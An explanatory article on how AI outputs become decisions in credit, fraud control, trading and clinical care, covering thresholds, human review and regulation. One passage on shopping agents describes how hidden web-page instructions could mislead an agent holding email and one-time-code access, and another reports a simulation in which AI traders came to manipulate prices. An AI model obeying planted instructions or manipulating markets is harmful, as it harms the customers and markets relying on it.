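# AI as adviser or decision-maker in finance and healthcare

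## How a model's output becomes a decision about a person

Banks, insurers and healthcare providers use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide whether to grant a loan, whether to let a payment through, how soon a patient needs to see a doctor, and whether a health plan will pay for a scan. A model here is a program that applies patterns from past cases to a new one. Its output may go to a loan officer or physician who makes the decision, or it may take effect automatically, before any employee has looked at the file. Lenders used both approaches long before current AI, so credit is the best-documented example of how data leads to a decision.

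### From data to action

A decision on a credit card application starts with the applicant's answers on the form and their file at a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the 2007 manual for examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the next steps. The developer (the organisation that builds the system; the deployer uses it to decide cases) gathers a sample of old applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the lender rejected. Statistical analysis cuts hundreds of characteristics down to a few that predict trouble, such as payment history, current debt and time with the present employer. Each answer earns points, and the points add up to a score. Some banks now use machine-learning methods such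 as neural networks instead of the points table, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from another US supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

A model's score affects a person only when someone attaches an action to it. Lenders do this by setting a threshold, the score at which the action changes, for example from approval to refusal. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must then send an adverse action notice, which gives reasons. Finally, the affected person, meaning the borrower, customer, patient or insured person whom the decision concerns, may be able to challenge it.

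Language models follow the same path, except that their output is text, such as a summary of a patient's record or a draft assessment of a claim, which has no natural cut-off. Either a person reads the text and acts, or the deployer writes a rule that turns part of it, such as "criteria met", into an action.

Mistakes at one step carry over into later steps. The FDIC chapter gives an example. If a bank does not report a customer's credit limit to the bureau, the scoring model may substitute the highest balance the customer ever drew. Someone who owes $1,800 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and who never owed more than $2,000, then appears to be using 90% of the available credit instead of 18%. The score drops, and the result can be wrong even if every later step works as designed.

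### Who acts, and who can stop it

A model's output can become a decision about a person in three ways. In decision support, a person considers the output and makes the decision. In automated decision-making, the decision takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. In supervision by exception, the model decides most cases and refers those that meet set rules to a person.

| Mode | Who acts | Who can stop the action | When a person first sees the case |
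|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person who has the model's output | The same person, by deciding otherwise | Before the action |
| Supervision by exception | Software in most cases, a person in the rest | A reviewer, in the cases the software passes on | Before the action in those cases; otherwise afterwards, if at all |
| Automated decision | Software | Staff who suspend the system, or who reverse the result later | After the action, if someone complains or checks |

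Whether a model advises or decides depends on how it is used, not on the model itself. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hospital algorithm that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the category alone fixes a patient's place in the queue, the hospital is making automated decisions. If a nurse sees the same output and has the time and authority to reorder the queue, the algorithm is providing decision support. How much real influence the nurse must have before the law stops regarding the decision as "solely automated" is a separate legal question. The ICO's companion chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives a fully automated example, in which a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit and no employee looks at the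 case unless the customer objects.

Medical terms for AI don't correspond neatly to these modes. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US physicians use to describe and bill their services, and its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* sorts AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. According to the AMA's explainer *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*, an assistive tool detects relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Before a revision in May 2026, the autonomous class had three levels. At level I, the software drew a conclusion, but nothing happened until a physician acted. At level II, it started a diagnosis or treatment step and gave an alert or opportunity for override. At level III, it started managing the patient, and a physician who disagreed had to intervene. A device labelled "autonomous"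 could therefore do no more than support decisions, so a buyer who wants to know what a product will do to patients has to ask about its level. According to the AMA's page *CPT Appendix S*, the May revision was meant to sharpen the distinctions between the three main categories.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a lender gains an amount G when a borrower repays and loses an amount L when a borrower defaults, and suppose the model puts an applicant's probability of default at p. Among many applicants like this one, a share 1 − p will repay and a share p will default. The average result of approving them is therefore

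(1 − p) × G − p × L.

A refusal brings in nothing. Approval is the better choice for the lender when the expression is above zero, which rearranges to

p < G / (G + L).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule, which covers any choice between two actions with unequal costs of error.

With a gain (G) of $300 and a loss (L) of $2,700, the threshold is 300 / 3,000, or 10%. If the loss is $5,700, the threshold falls to 300 / 6,000, or 5%. An applicant with a 7% probability of default gets the card at the 10% threshold, where lending to such people earns an average of $90 each, but is refused at the 5% threshold, where it loses an average of $120 each. The applicant's file and the model are the same in both cases. Whoever set G and L therefore helped make this decision, and every other decision the system will produce, without seeing any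 of the applicants.

The formula makes L and G look much more definite than they are. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a study of how often lenders depart from their ratings, cites the statistician Hand's comment that such cost values are generally extremely difficult to determine. L depends on how much the lender recovers after a default and what the recovery costs, as the profit calculation in *Task-Based Learning via Task-Oriented Prediction Network with Applications in Finance* (2019) shows. L also grows with the size of the loan, so one lender may need many thresholds. G depends on the interest rate, which the lender chooses.

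Even valuing a refusal at zero is an assumption. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) drops it because a lender who refuses one customer will offer the money to another. If that other customer brings in $120 on average, an approval has to be expected to bring in more than that, and the threshold in the first example falls from 10% to 6%.

The threshold is easy to miscalculate. A code example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, weighs a missed default at 5 and a wrongly refused good customer at 1, and gives the threshold as 1/5, the ratio of the two costs. Elkan's rule gives a threshold of 1/6. A lender who used 1/5 would approve applicants whose probability of default is between 1/6 and 1/5, and would lose money on them on average.

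All of this also assumes that p is a true probability. Most scores only rank people by risk, so a lender has to calibrate them, using borrowers' actual repayment records to convert each score into a default rate. In a hypothetical example from the FDIC chapter, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 customers at a certain score default, but at the bank 5 in 20 do. Using the $300 and $2,700 figures above, a bank that relied on the chart would expect to earn an average of $150 per customer at that score but would lose $450.

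Management can also move the threshold for reasons unrelated to any applicant's risk. The FDIC chapter notes that a bank can lower its cut-off score to grow, accepting higher losses. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) tested many thresholds on one lending model, measuring profit, approval rates and the gaps between groups of applicants. Stricter thresholds generally improved the return and reduced the volume of loans, while the gaps followed no simple pattern. The study favoured a threshold of about 0.98 as a compromise between fairness and profit. If that figure is a probability of repayment, profit alone would justify it only where a default costs 49 times what a good loan earns. The result comes from a single model and is a poor guide to where other lenders should set their thresholds, but it shows how far a second objective can move a threshold.

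Changing the decision rule can change who is approved even when the number of approvals stays the same. An illustration in an OCC handbook divides 2,500 borrowers into 25 equal cells according to two different scores. Approving the best 1,500 borrowers on one score alone gives a delinquency rate of 5.7%. Approving the same number by choosing the 15 best cells on both scores together gives 5.1%. By the handbook's figures, switching from the first rule to the second means that 300 people lose their approval and 300 others gain one.

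### One system that both decides and advises

According to the OCC, most large retail lenders let software approve applications with high scores and reject those with low scores, and send borderline cases to staff. Bankers call this a "gray zone" strategy.

A hypothetical lender with the 10% threshold receives 10,000 applications. Software approves the 6,500 applicants whose default probability is under 6% and refuses the 2,000 above 15%. Employees decide the other 1,500 applications, which fall on both sides of the threshold, after seeing the score and the file. The same model's output therefore determines 8,500 decisions and serves as advice in 1,500. This share of automated decisions is not extreme. Upstart (2026), a US lending platform, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, though that figure doesn't show how it handles refusals.

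The employees in the middle band are reviewers, people who check a model's output before or after it takes effect. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the model's recommendation with a different decision. Bank supervisors are wary of overrides, and the FDIC considers a high volume of them equivalent to having no cut-off at all. Whether reviewers reduce errors is an empirical question. The edges of the band, here 6% and 15%, are also thresholds, and their placement depends partly on staffing. If the lender can pay for only 1,000 reviews, it has to narrow the band, and 500 fewer people get a human review.

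The cases the software decides include both false positives and false negatives. In lending, a positive result usually means a prediction of default, so a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. In medicine, a false positive is a healthy patient whom the test marks as ill, and a false negative is a missed illness. Suppose the 2,000 refused applicants have an average default probability of 25%, and the 6,500 approved ones 3%. About 195 of the approved applicants will default. Of the refused applicants, 500 would have defaulted and 1,500 would have repaid.

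Three out of four people refused would have paid the money back. Refusing the whole group still makes financial sense for the lender, since approving it would earn $450,000 from the good customers and lose $1,350,000 on the bad ones. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where it can be rational to block a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. G and L measure only the lender's gain and loss, so the formula leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the person refused, unless somebody decides to include it.

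### How finance and healthcare differ

The same chain operates in a clinic. The clearest difference is volume. Card lending depends on economies of scale, and the OCC describes its operations as highly automated. Having a person read every file would undermine much of the business case. Patients usually see a clinician anyway, so a human decision adds less to the cost. A card payment also needs an answer while the customer is at the till, which leaves no time for human review, whereas a specialist can often read a scan later the same day. Emergency triage is an exception because it also requires quick decisions.

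A bank can reverse many of its errors, for example by unfreezing an account or granting a loan it refused a month earlier, but by then the customer may have missed the rent or lost the house. In healthcare, correcting the record does not undo a wrong dose or a year's delay in treating a cancer.

Different mistakes also go unnoticed in finance and healthcare. Credit scores typically predict behaviour over six months to two years, so a lender learns about its bad approvals within that time. It hardly ever learns about its bad refusals, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. Developers have to guess how these applicants would have behaved because, as the FDIC chapter explains, lending to them just to find out would cost too much. In medical screening, false alarms come to light because patients whom the model flags have further tests. Patients it clears go home, so a missed illness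 may stay unnoticed until symptoms appear.

Physicians hold personal licences and can lose them for bad decisions. Someone who approves card applications usually has no comparable licence, and the bank answers to a banking supervisor. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional healthcare as a system in which providers hold the power to decide and mature institutions hold them to account, and argues that AI complicates this arrangement. The AMA's position is that the physician stays in charge. Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the AMA's taxonomy, says in *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that even autonomous devices will remain under the judgment of "the prudent physician". That fits level I of the taxonomy better than level III, where treatment starts unless a physician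 intervenes.

Health insurers belong partly to finance and partly to healthcare. Many require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They handle these requests in bulk, as a bank handles loan applications, but a wrong refusal can delay a patient's care.

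## Lending, fraud control and payments: what is left to software

An applicant asks an online lender for $10,000 over three years. Before the lender pays out any money, software usually makes several decisions about the applicant, only some of which depend on the credit score.

### From application to offer

The lender first checks the applicant's identity. US banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each new customer, and software compares these with credit bureau records and other databases. It may also match a selfie to the photo on a driving licence, or check whether the same phone has recently submitted many applications. A failed check stops the application, or passes it to staff, before the lender assesses whether the applicant can repay. People who have recently moved house, changed their name or arrived from abroad can fail even if they are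 very likely to repay.

The lender then checks the applicant's credit file. Many lenders start with a "soft" inquiry, which doesn't affect the applicant's score, and wait until the applicant wants to go ahead before making a "hard" inquiry, which other lenders can see. The model uses the file to calculate a score. An applicant with no file doesn't get an ordinary score, so the lender has to use another model, pass the application to a member of staff or refuse it.

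Even if the model puts our applicant's probability of default at 4%, well within the lender's threshold, the lender's policy rules can still stop the loan. These are fixed conditions that apply whatever the score, such as a minimum age, no recent bankruptcy, or a limit on the share of income spent on debt payments. If the applicant earns $4,000 a month, already pays $1,300 on other debts and would pay about $332 on the new loan, debt payments would take 40.8% of income. A lender with a 40% limit would refuse. An $8,000 loan would lower the new payment to about $266 and the share to 39.2%, so the same software could immediately offer the smaller loan.

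Software then sets the price. Take a simpler loan, repaid in one sum after a year, by a lender that pays 5% for its own funds and recovers 40% of the principal when a borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even at the interest rate r for which

(1 − p) × (1 + r) + p × 0.4 = 1.05.

At a default probability of 4%, r is about 7.7%, and at 8% it is about 10.7%, before the lender adds its running costs and profit. Charging riskier borrowers more lets a lender accept people it would otherwise turn away, because it gains more from each good loan and can therefore tolerate a higher probability of default. But a higher rate also raises the borrower's payments, which can make default more likely and push the application back over the debt ceiling. Approval or refusal is therefore only part of the outcome, since an applicant who gets the loan can still do badly because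 of the rate.

Last, the lender verifies the applicant's claims, for example by reading payslips or connecting to a bank account. If the software can't confirm the income, an application that would otherwise be approved goes to staff for review.

Several companies may share these steps. Upstart provides AI models to banks and credit unions, and the rating agency KBRA lists Cross River, FinWise, Customers Bank and DR Bank as originators of Upstart's consumer loans. According to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026), Upstart plans its own national bank, which would become the "primary originator" and displace the banks that are now the lenders of record. The model's developer and deployer would then largely be the same company.

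### How many decisions involve no staff

Upstart says that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart", though employees of its partner banks may still be involved. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 1.5 million loans worth $11 billion for that year. If the 90% rate held throughout the year, at least 1.35 million of them went through without an Upstart employee. The number of loans rose by 115% in 2025, while headcount, according to the company's letter to shareholders, rose by 18%, so the number of loans per employee rose by about 80%.

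The share of loans approved by software can differ from the share of applications it decides. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Software approves 270 and refuses 500, and staff handle the other 230, of which 30 become loans. The lender can truthfully report that 90% of its 300 loans were automated, even though staff handled 23% of the applicants. A different pattern of refusals could widen the gap or reverse it. A lender that wanted to show how much it delegates to software would publish separate rates for approvals, refusals and prices.

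Regulators survey more firms but ask them a different question. The latest survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England published in October with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 86% of which use AI. Of the 196, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal). Those 105 firms gave the following answers.

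| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Decision support | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is two firms. No more than 9% had agents that executed trades, started payments or approved customer outcomes, or expected to have them within the coming year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms now and 34% with planned deployments.

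Upstart's 90% and the survey's 2% can both be right, because a credit model with a threshold performs one narrow step and need not count as an agent. A bank could therefore report no autonomous agents even if software decided nine in ten of its card applications. The survey's 2% is also not comparable with the 2% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which counted uses of AI instead of firms. That report found, as DIGIT reported at the time, that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. None of these figures measures the share of all credit decisions in a country that take effect without a member of staff, and nobody appears to publish it.

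In the survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms regarded as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times coverage, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Firms were describing themselves, so their true understanding is unlikely to be higher. A bank in this position has handed part of the decision to both software and another company, and a faulty update from a large supplier could reach the customers of many banks on the same day.

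### Does a loan officer's judgement help?

Lenders automate partly to save money. It is harder to tell whether automation also improves their decisions, because they usually give difficult cases to staff and easy ones to software. A fair comparison has to test both on equally difficult cases.

*Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams that first circulated in 2020, compared automated with human underwriting. The lender assigned applications at random to one or the other, so the two groups of applicants were alike on average. Software-underwritten loans earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. The advantage was greater for complex loans and where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The study attributes the result both to these conflicts and to people's difficulty in weighing many factors at once.

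For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a platform that supplied lenders with an AI-based model for business credit. They randomly gave some of the lenders a slider to adjust the model's recommendation. Lenders with the slider had better credit outcomes than those without it. One plausible reason is that they had information the model lacked, such as a customer's lost contract or a dispute behind a late payment.

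These two findings are more compatible than they first seem, because a person replaced the model in the car-loan experiment but adjusted the model's recommendation in the business-credit experiment. Together they suggest that staff who decide from scratch do worse than software, but that staff with a specific piece of extra knowledge can improve on it. They do not support giving staff a general power to overrule the score on instinct.

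It is uncertain how far these two results apply to current models, and one may hold up better than the other. The slider's value depended on information outside the model's data, and newer systems can read far more, including bank transactions, correspondence and accounts. If the model can use that soft information, staff have less to add. A loan officer's incentives, however, don't change when the model improves. Both experiments also measured success from the lender's side, and neither shows how many of the people who were refused would have repaid.

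Upstart has tried to fill that last gap in its data. In its annual report, the company describes a model, released at the end of 2025, trained on data linking past applicants to similar loans they took from other lenders. It reports that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. The linked data only partly makes up for the missing records of refused applicants, because people refused by every lender have no loan to track.

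### Discrimination with and without a face-to-face meeting

People have hoped that automation would end racial discrimination in lending because, unlike a loan officer, a program that receives only financial data can't see or hear the applicant. Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace tested this idea on US mortgages in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*.

Differences in mortgage rates are usually hard to interpret because a lender can defend a higher rate by pointing to higher risk. The study avoids this problem by using the American system of mortgage guarantees. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages against default and set their fees using a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender's credit risk is the same for everyone within a cell of the grid, so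 if Black and Latino borrowers pay more than others in the same cell, credit risk can't explain the difference.

In the 2019 working paper, minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on mortgages to buy a house and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to roughly $200 a year. Lenders that took applications online and processed them by algorithm also charged minority borrowers more, but the gap was about 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders.

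The published version of 2022 does not generally support the 40% figure that became the headline. In that version, the gaps at algorithmic lenders were similar to those at other lenders for mortgages with a Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantee, and smaller only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The difference in price therefore remained even without the meeting. The paper estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year. An algorithm that charges more to people who are unlikely to compare offers can produce such a gap without any data on race, if minority borrowers have fewer lenders nearby or less time to shop around.

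The evidence on access to credit is more favorable to automation than the evidence on its price. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the emergency loans available to US firms during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government carried the credit risk, but private lenders chose whom to serve. Black-owned firms got their loans disproportionately from automated lenders, and traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms when they automated their loan processing.

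None of this tests the models lenders use in 2026. The mortgage data end in 2019, and the study sorted lenders by how they took applications, without examining their models. More flexible models could also widen the gap. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted mortgage defaults with both older statistical methods and machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from switching to machine learning. A lender that wants to know how its own system treats different groups has to compare its approvals and prices across those groups.

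### Blocked payments and frozen accounts

Software has to make the first decision on card payments and instant transfers. A loan applicant can wait a day for an answer, but a card payment has to clear within seconds, and after an instant transfer a fraudster can move the money on before an employee reviews it.

Because fraud is rare, most alarms are false even when the model is good. Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that the model blocks 800 of them along with 0.5% of the honest ones. That is 4,995 honest payments, or about six in seven of all those blocked. Staff would need about 480 hours to check all 5,795 blocked payments at five minutes each.

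The number of honest customers a bank stops depends on what it thinks a false alarm costs. If it values one at £5, then under the threshold calculation from lending it should block a £1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 0.5%. If it values one at £50, the threshold rises to 4.8%. The bank bears much of the loss from missed fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. False alarms bring the bank some complaints and lose it a few customers, but the rest of the harm falls on the customer whose payment is blocked, so the bank has an incentive to block too much.

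A blocked payment does little harm to many customers, who confirm it on their phone and try again. But a blocked transfer on the day of a house purchase can endanger the sale. UK law now also lets banks hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That is long enough for someone to telephone the customer.

A frozen account is especially serious because it stops wages, rent and food shopping all at once. During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried state unemployment benefits. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the bank replaced proper investigations in 2020 with a filter, a simple set of flags that automatically froze accounts. People who had just lost their jobs could no longer get their benefits. In 2022 the bureau and the Office of the Comptroller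 of the Currency fined the bank a combined $225 million. The filter did this damage without advanced AI. The bank's mistake was to use an alert designed for the first few seconds in place of the investigation that should have followed.

Freezes over suspected money laundering can last longer and require a person to take part. Software raises an alert, and in the UK a designated bank officer decides whether to report the suspicion to the National Crime Agency and ask for permission to proceed. The agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that. Bank staff can commit an offence by telling the customer about the report, so the customer may go weeks without access to the frozen money or an explanation.

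### Knight Capital and the speed of trading software

The argument from speed assumes that somebody can step in when the software goes wrong. On 1 August 2012, nobody at Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock trading firms, managed to do so in time. According to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers, and the eighth still contained a disused function. When the market opened, customers' orders triggered that function, which kept sending trades without detecting that it had already filled the orders.

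Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Automatic emails had pointed to the fault before the market opened, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well. Knight lacked a mechanical check, such as one that compared the orders leaving the system with those coming in and shut the system off when they diverged.

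Knight's program was conventional software that followed its instructions. Firms are cautious about giving AI the same freedom. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let it decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网. But caution within each firm may not be enough. The same article describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI traders that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices by reacting to one another's moves. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November of a related effect, in which AI systems in payments, trading and investment could amplify volatility when many of them respond to similar information. A kill switch at one firm does little to prevent this, since every system may be working as its owner intended.

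### Agents that spend a customer's money

Few financial firms let AI agents start payments, but their customers have begun using their own agents to do so. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers who pay $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

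How much a customer delegates to a shopping agent depends on the instruction and the settings. If the agent fills a basket and waits for the customer to press "pay", it is providing decision support. If the customer tells it to keep the kitchen stocked and doesn't review each order, every purchase is an automated decision, though unusually the person affected is also the one who delegated the authority. A spending cap, a list of permitted shops or a rule that purchases above $50 need confirmation would turn this into supervision by exception, with the customer setting the thresholds as a lender's management does for loans.

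These agents can have much more access than their tasks require. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things they can reach, and phone notifications for some of them. Shops and banks send password-reset links by email, and notifications often display the one-time codes that banks use to confirm a payment. A customer who connects both so that an agent can order groceries may have given it the means to pass security checks meant to prove that the customer was present. Anyone who can mislead the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, could try to exploit the same access.

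The model that uses this authority can also change. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. The system that spends a customer's money in December may therefore not be the one the customer tried in October.

A purchase made by an AI agent is hard for a bank to classify. It has the right card number and perhaps the right code, but it comes at machine speed from an unfamiliar device, as a theft can. If the bank's fraud model blocks the purchase, the agent cannot do its job, but a model trained to let agents through may also let through thieves' software. Refunds are uncertain as well. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it and has not told the bank to stop. The rule was written with people in mind,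 and it is unsettled how it applies to an agent that buys the wrong thing. The FCA called in July for tougher rules as such services spread, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Until such rules exist, the most dependable limit on an agent's authority is one the agent cannot change, such as a separate card with a small balance.

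## Diagnosis and prescribing: what is left to software

The output of clinical software ranges from warnings that a doctor can dismiss to prescriptions that can reach a pharmacy before any doctor reads them. The table orders the main uses by how much the software does alone.

| Use | What the software does alone | What a clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Displays a warning, for example about two drugs that interact | Decides whether to change the order |
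| Suggested diagnosis | Lists conditions that fit the record | Examines the patient and makes the diagnosis |
| Sorting of scans | Moves urgent-looking scans up the queue or messages a specialist | Reads every scan |
| Diagnosis without a specialist | Reports that a disease is present or absent | Treats the patients who test positive |
| Prescription | Sends an order to a pharmacy | Decides the cases the software passes on |

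Alerts and suggested diagnoses are decision support, because nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts. Sorting scans, however, affects patients directly. Viz.ai's stroke software, which US regulators authorised in 2018, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and messages a specialist while the radiologist's normal reading goes ahead. If it misses a blockage, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue. But if software reorders the queue by moving ten scans to the front, and each takes six minutes to read, everyone else waits an extra hour. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink, certified in 2022, can report on healthy-looking chest X-rays that no radiologist has read.

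### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the developer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from this. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
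2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

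The first condition settles many cases. Software that analyzes a retinal photograph or a CT scan is a device, no matter how well its developer explains it. A program that checks a medication list for interactions and links each warning to the drug's official label can meet all four conditions.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to tell clinicians in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. A doctor can check a recommendation that rests on a named guideline and the patient's last two blood pressure readings, but has nothing to check if the software shows only "high risk: 0.83". Software for urgent decisions tends to remain a device, because someone with two minutes to act can't review much.

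The January revision relaxed a related rule. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options did not qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This allows unregulated decision support to look more like a decision, because a single answer doesn't prompt a doctor to compare alternatives as a list does. The fourth condition also concerns what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, so a product can meet it even if doctors in a busy clinic never open the explanation.

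The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so the developer of software that gives a diagnosis directly to a patient, or acts without a clinician, normally needs the FDA's permission. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the developer usually submits a "De Novo" request with evidence that the device is safe and effective. Developers of later products can then gain clearance by showing that their products are substantially equivalent to the first.

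### A diagnosis with no eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can progress far before the patient notices any loss of sight, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, usually every year. Many patients miss them, partly because the examinations require a separate appointment. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to make this diagnosis without a specialist interpreting the images. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

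A member of staff at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision. The software checks image quality and prompts the operator to retake poor photographs. Separate detectors then look for signs such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. If the result is above the threshold for "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the clinic tells the patient to come back in 12 months. No specialist has to look at the negative images, so the software's negative result normally stands until the next test.

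The authorisation was based on a trial at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and analysed results from 819. A reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more extensive imaging. The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set beforehand. Abràmoff founded the company, which is a reason for caution, but the reading centre was independent and the developers had to finalise the software before the trial.

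At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system refers 87 of them and tells 13 to come back in a year. It also refers about 84 people who don't have it, so nearly half of the referrals are false alarms. The 13 missed cases are the more dangerous errors. But many of these patients might otherwise have had no examination, so the effect on access matters as much as the error rate.

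The evidence on access is encouraging. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 either had the AI examination during a diabetes appointment or received a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, against 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, between 2019 and 2021, testing rates at Johns Hopkins Medicine primary care sites rose 7.6 percentage points more at sites that introduced the AI than at those that did not. Among Black patients, testing rates rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell by 0.6 points at the others.

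The Johns Hopkins sites weren't chosen at random, so some of the gain may have other causes. The trial is stronger evidence, but it tested an examination in the same building and a diagnosis by software together. A clinic that photographed the eyes and sent the images to a remote specialist would also save patients the trip. The software adds an immediate answer and removes the need for a specialist to read every image.

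### How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

A prescription goes a step beyond a diagnosis because a pharmacist can act on it straight away. US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a program that can suspend state rules for a company while it tests a new use of AI. Under this program, Doctronic, a health technology company, has used AI to renew prescriptions for patients in the state since the winter of 2025–26. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

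The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows the AI to renew an existing prescription in Utah for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The original list of drugs the AI may renew, which *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts at 192, ranges from melatonin and vitamin C to antidepressants, diabetes medicines and blood thinners, so the risk of a wrong renewal varies greatly between requests.

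A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to the patient. If it can't, the request ends. Otherwise, the system queries Surescripts, a network that supplies prescription histories, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule differs, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician.

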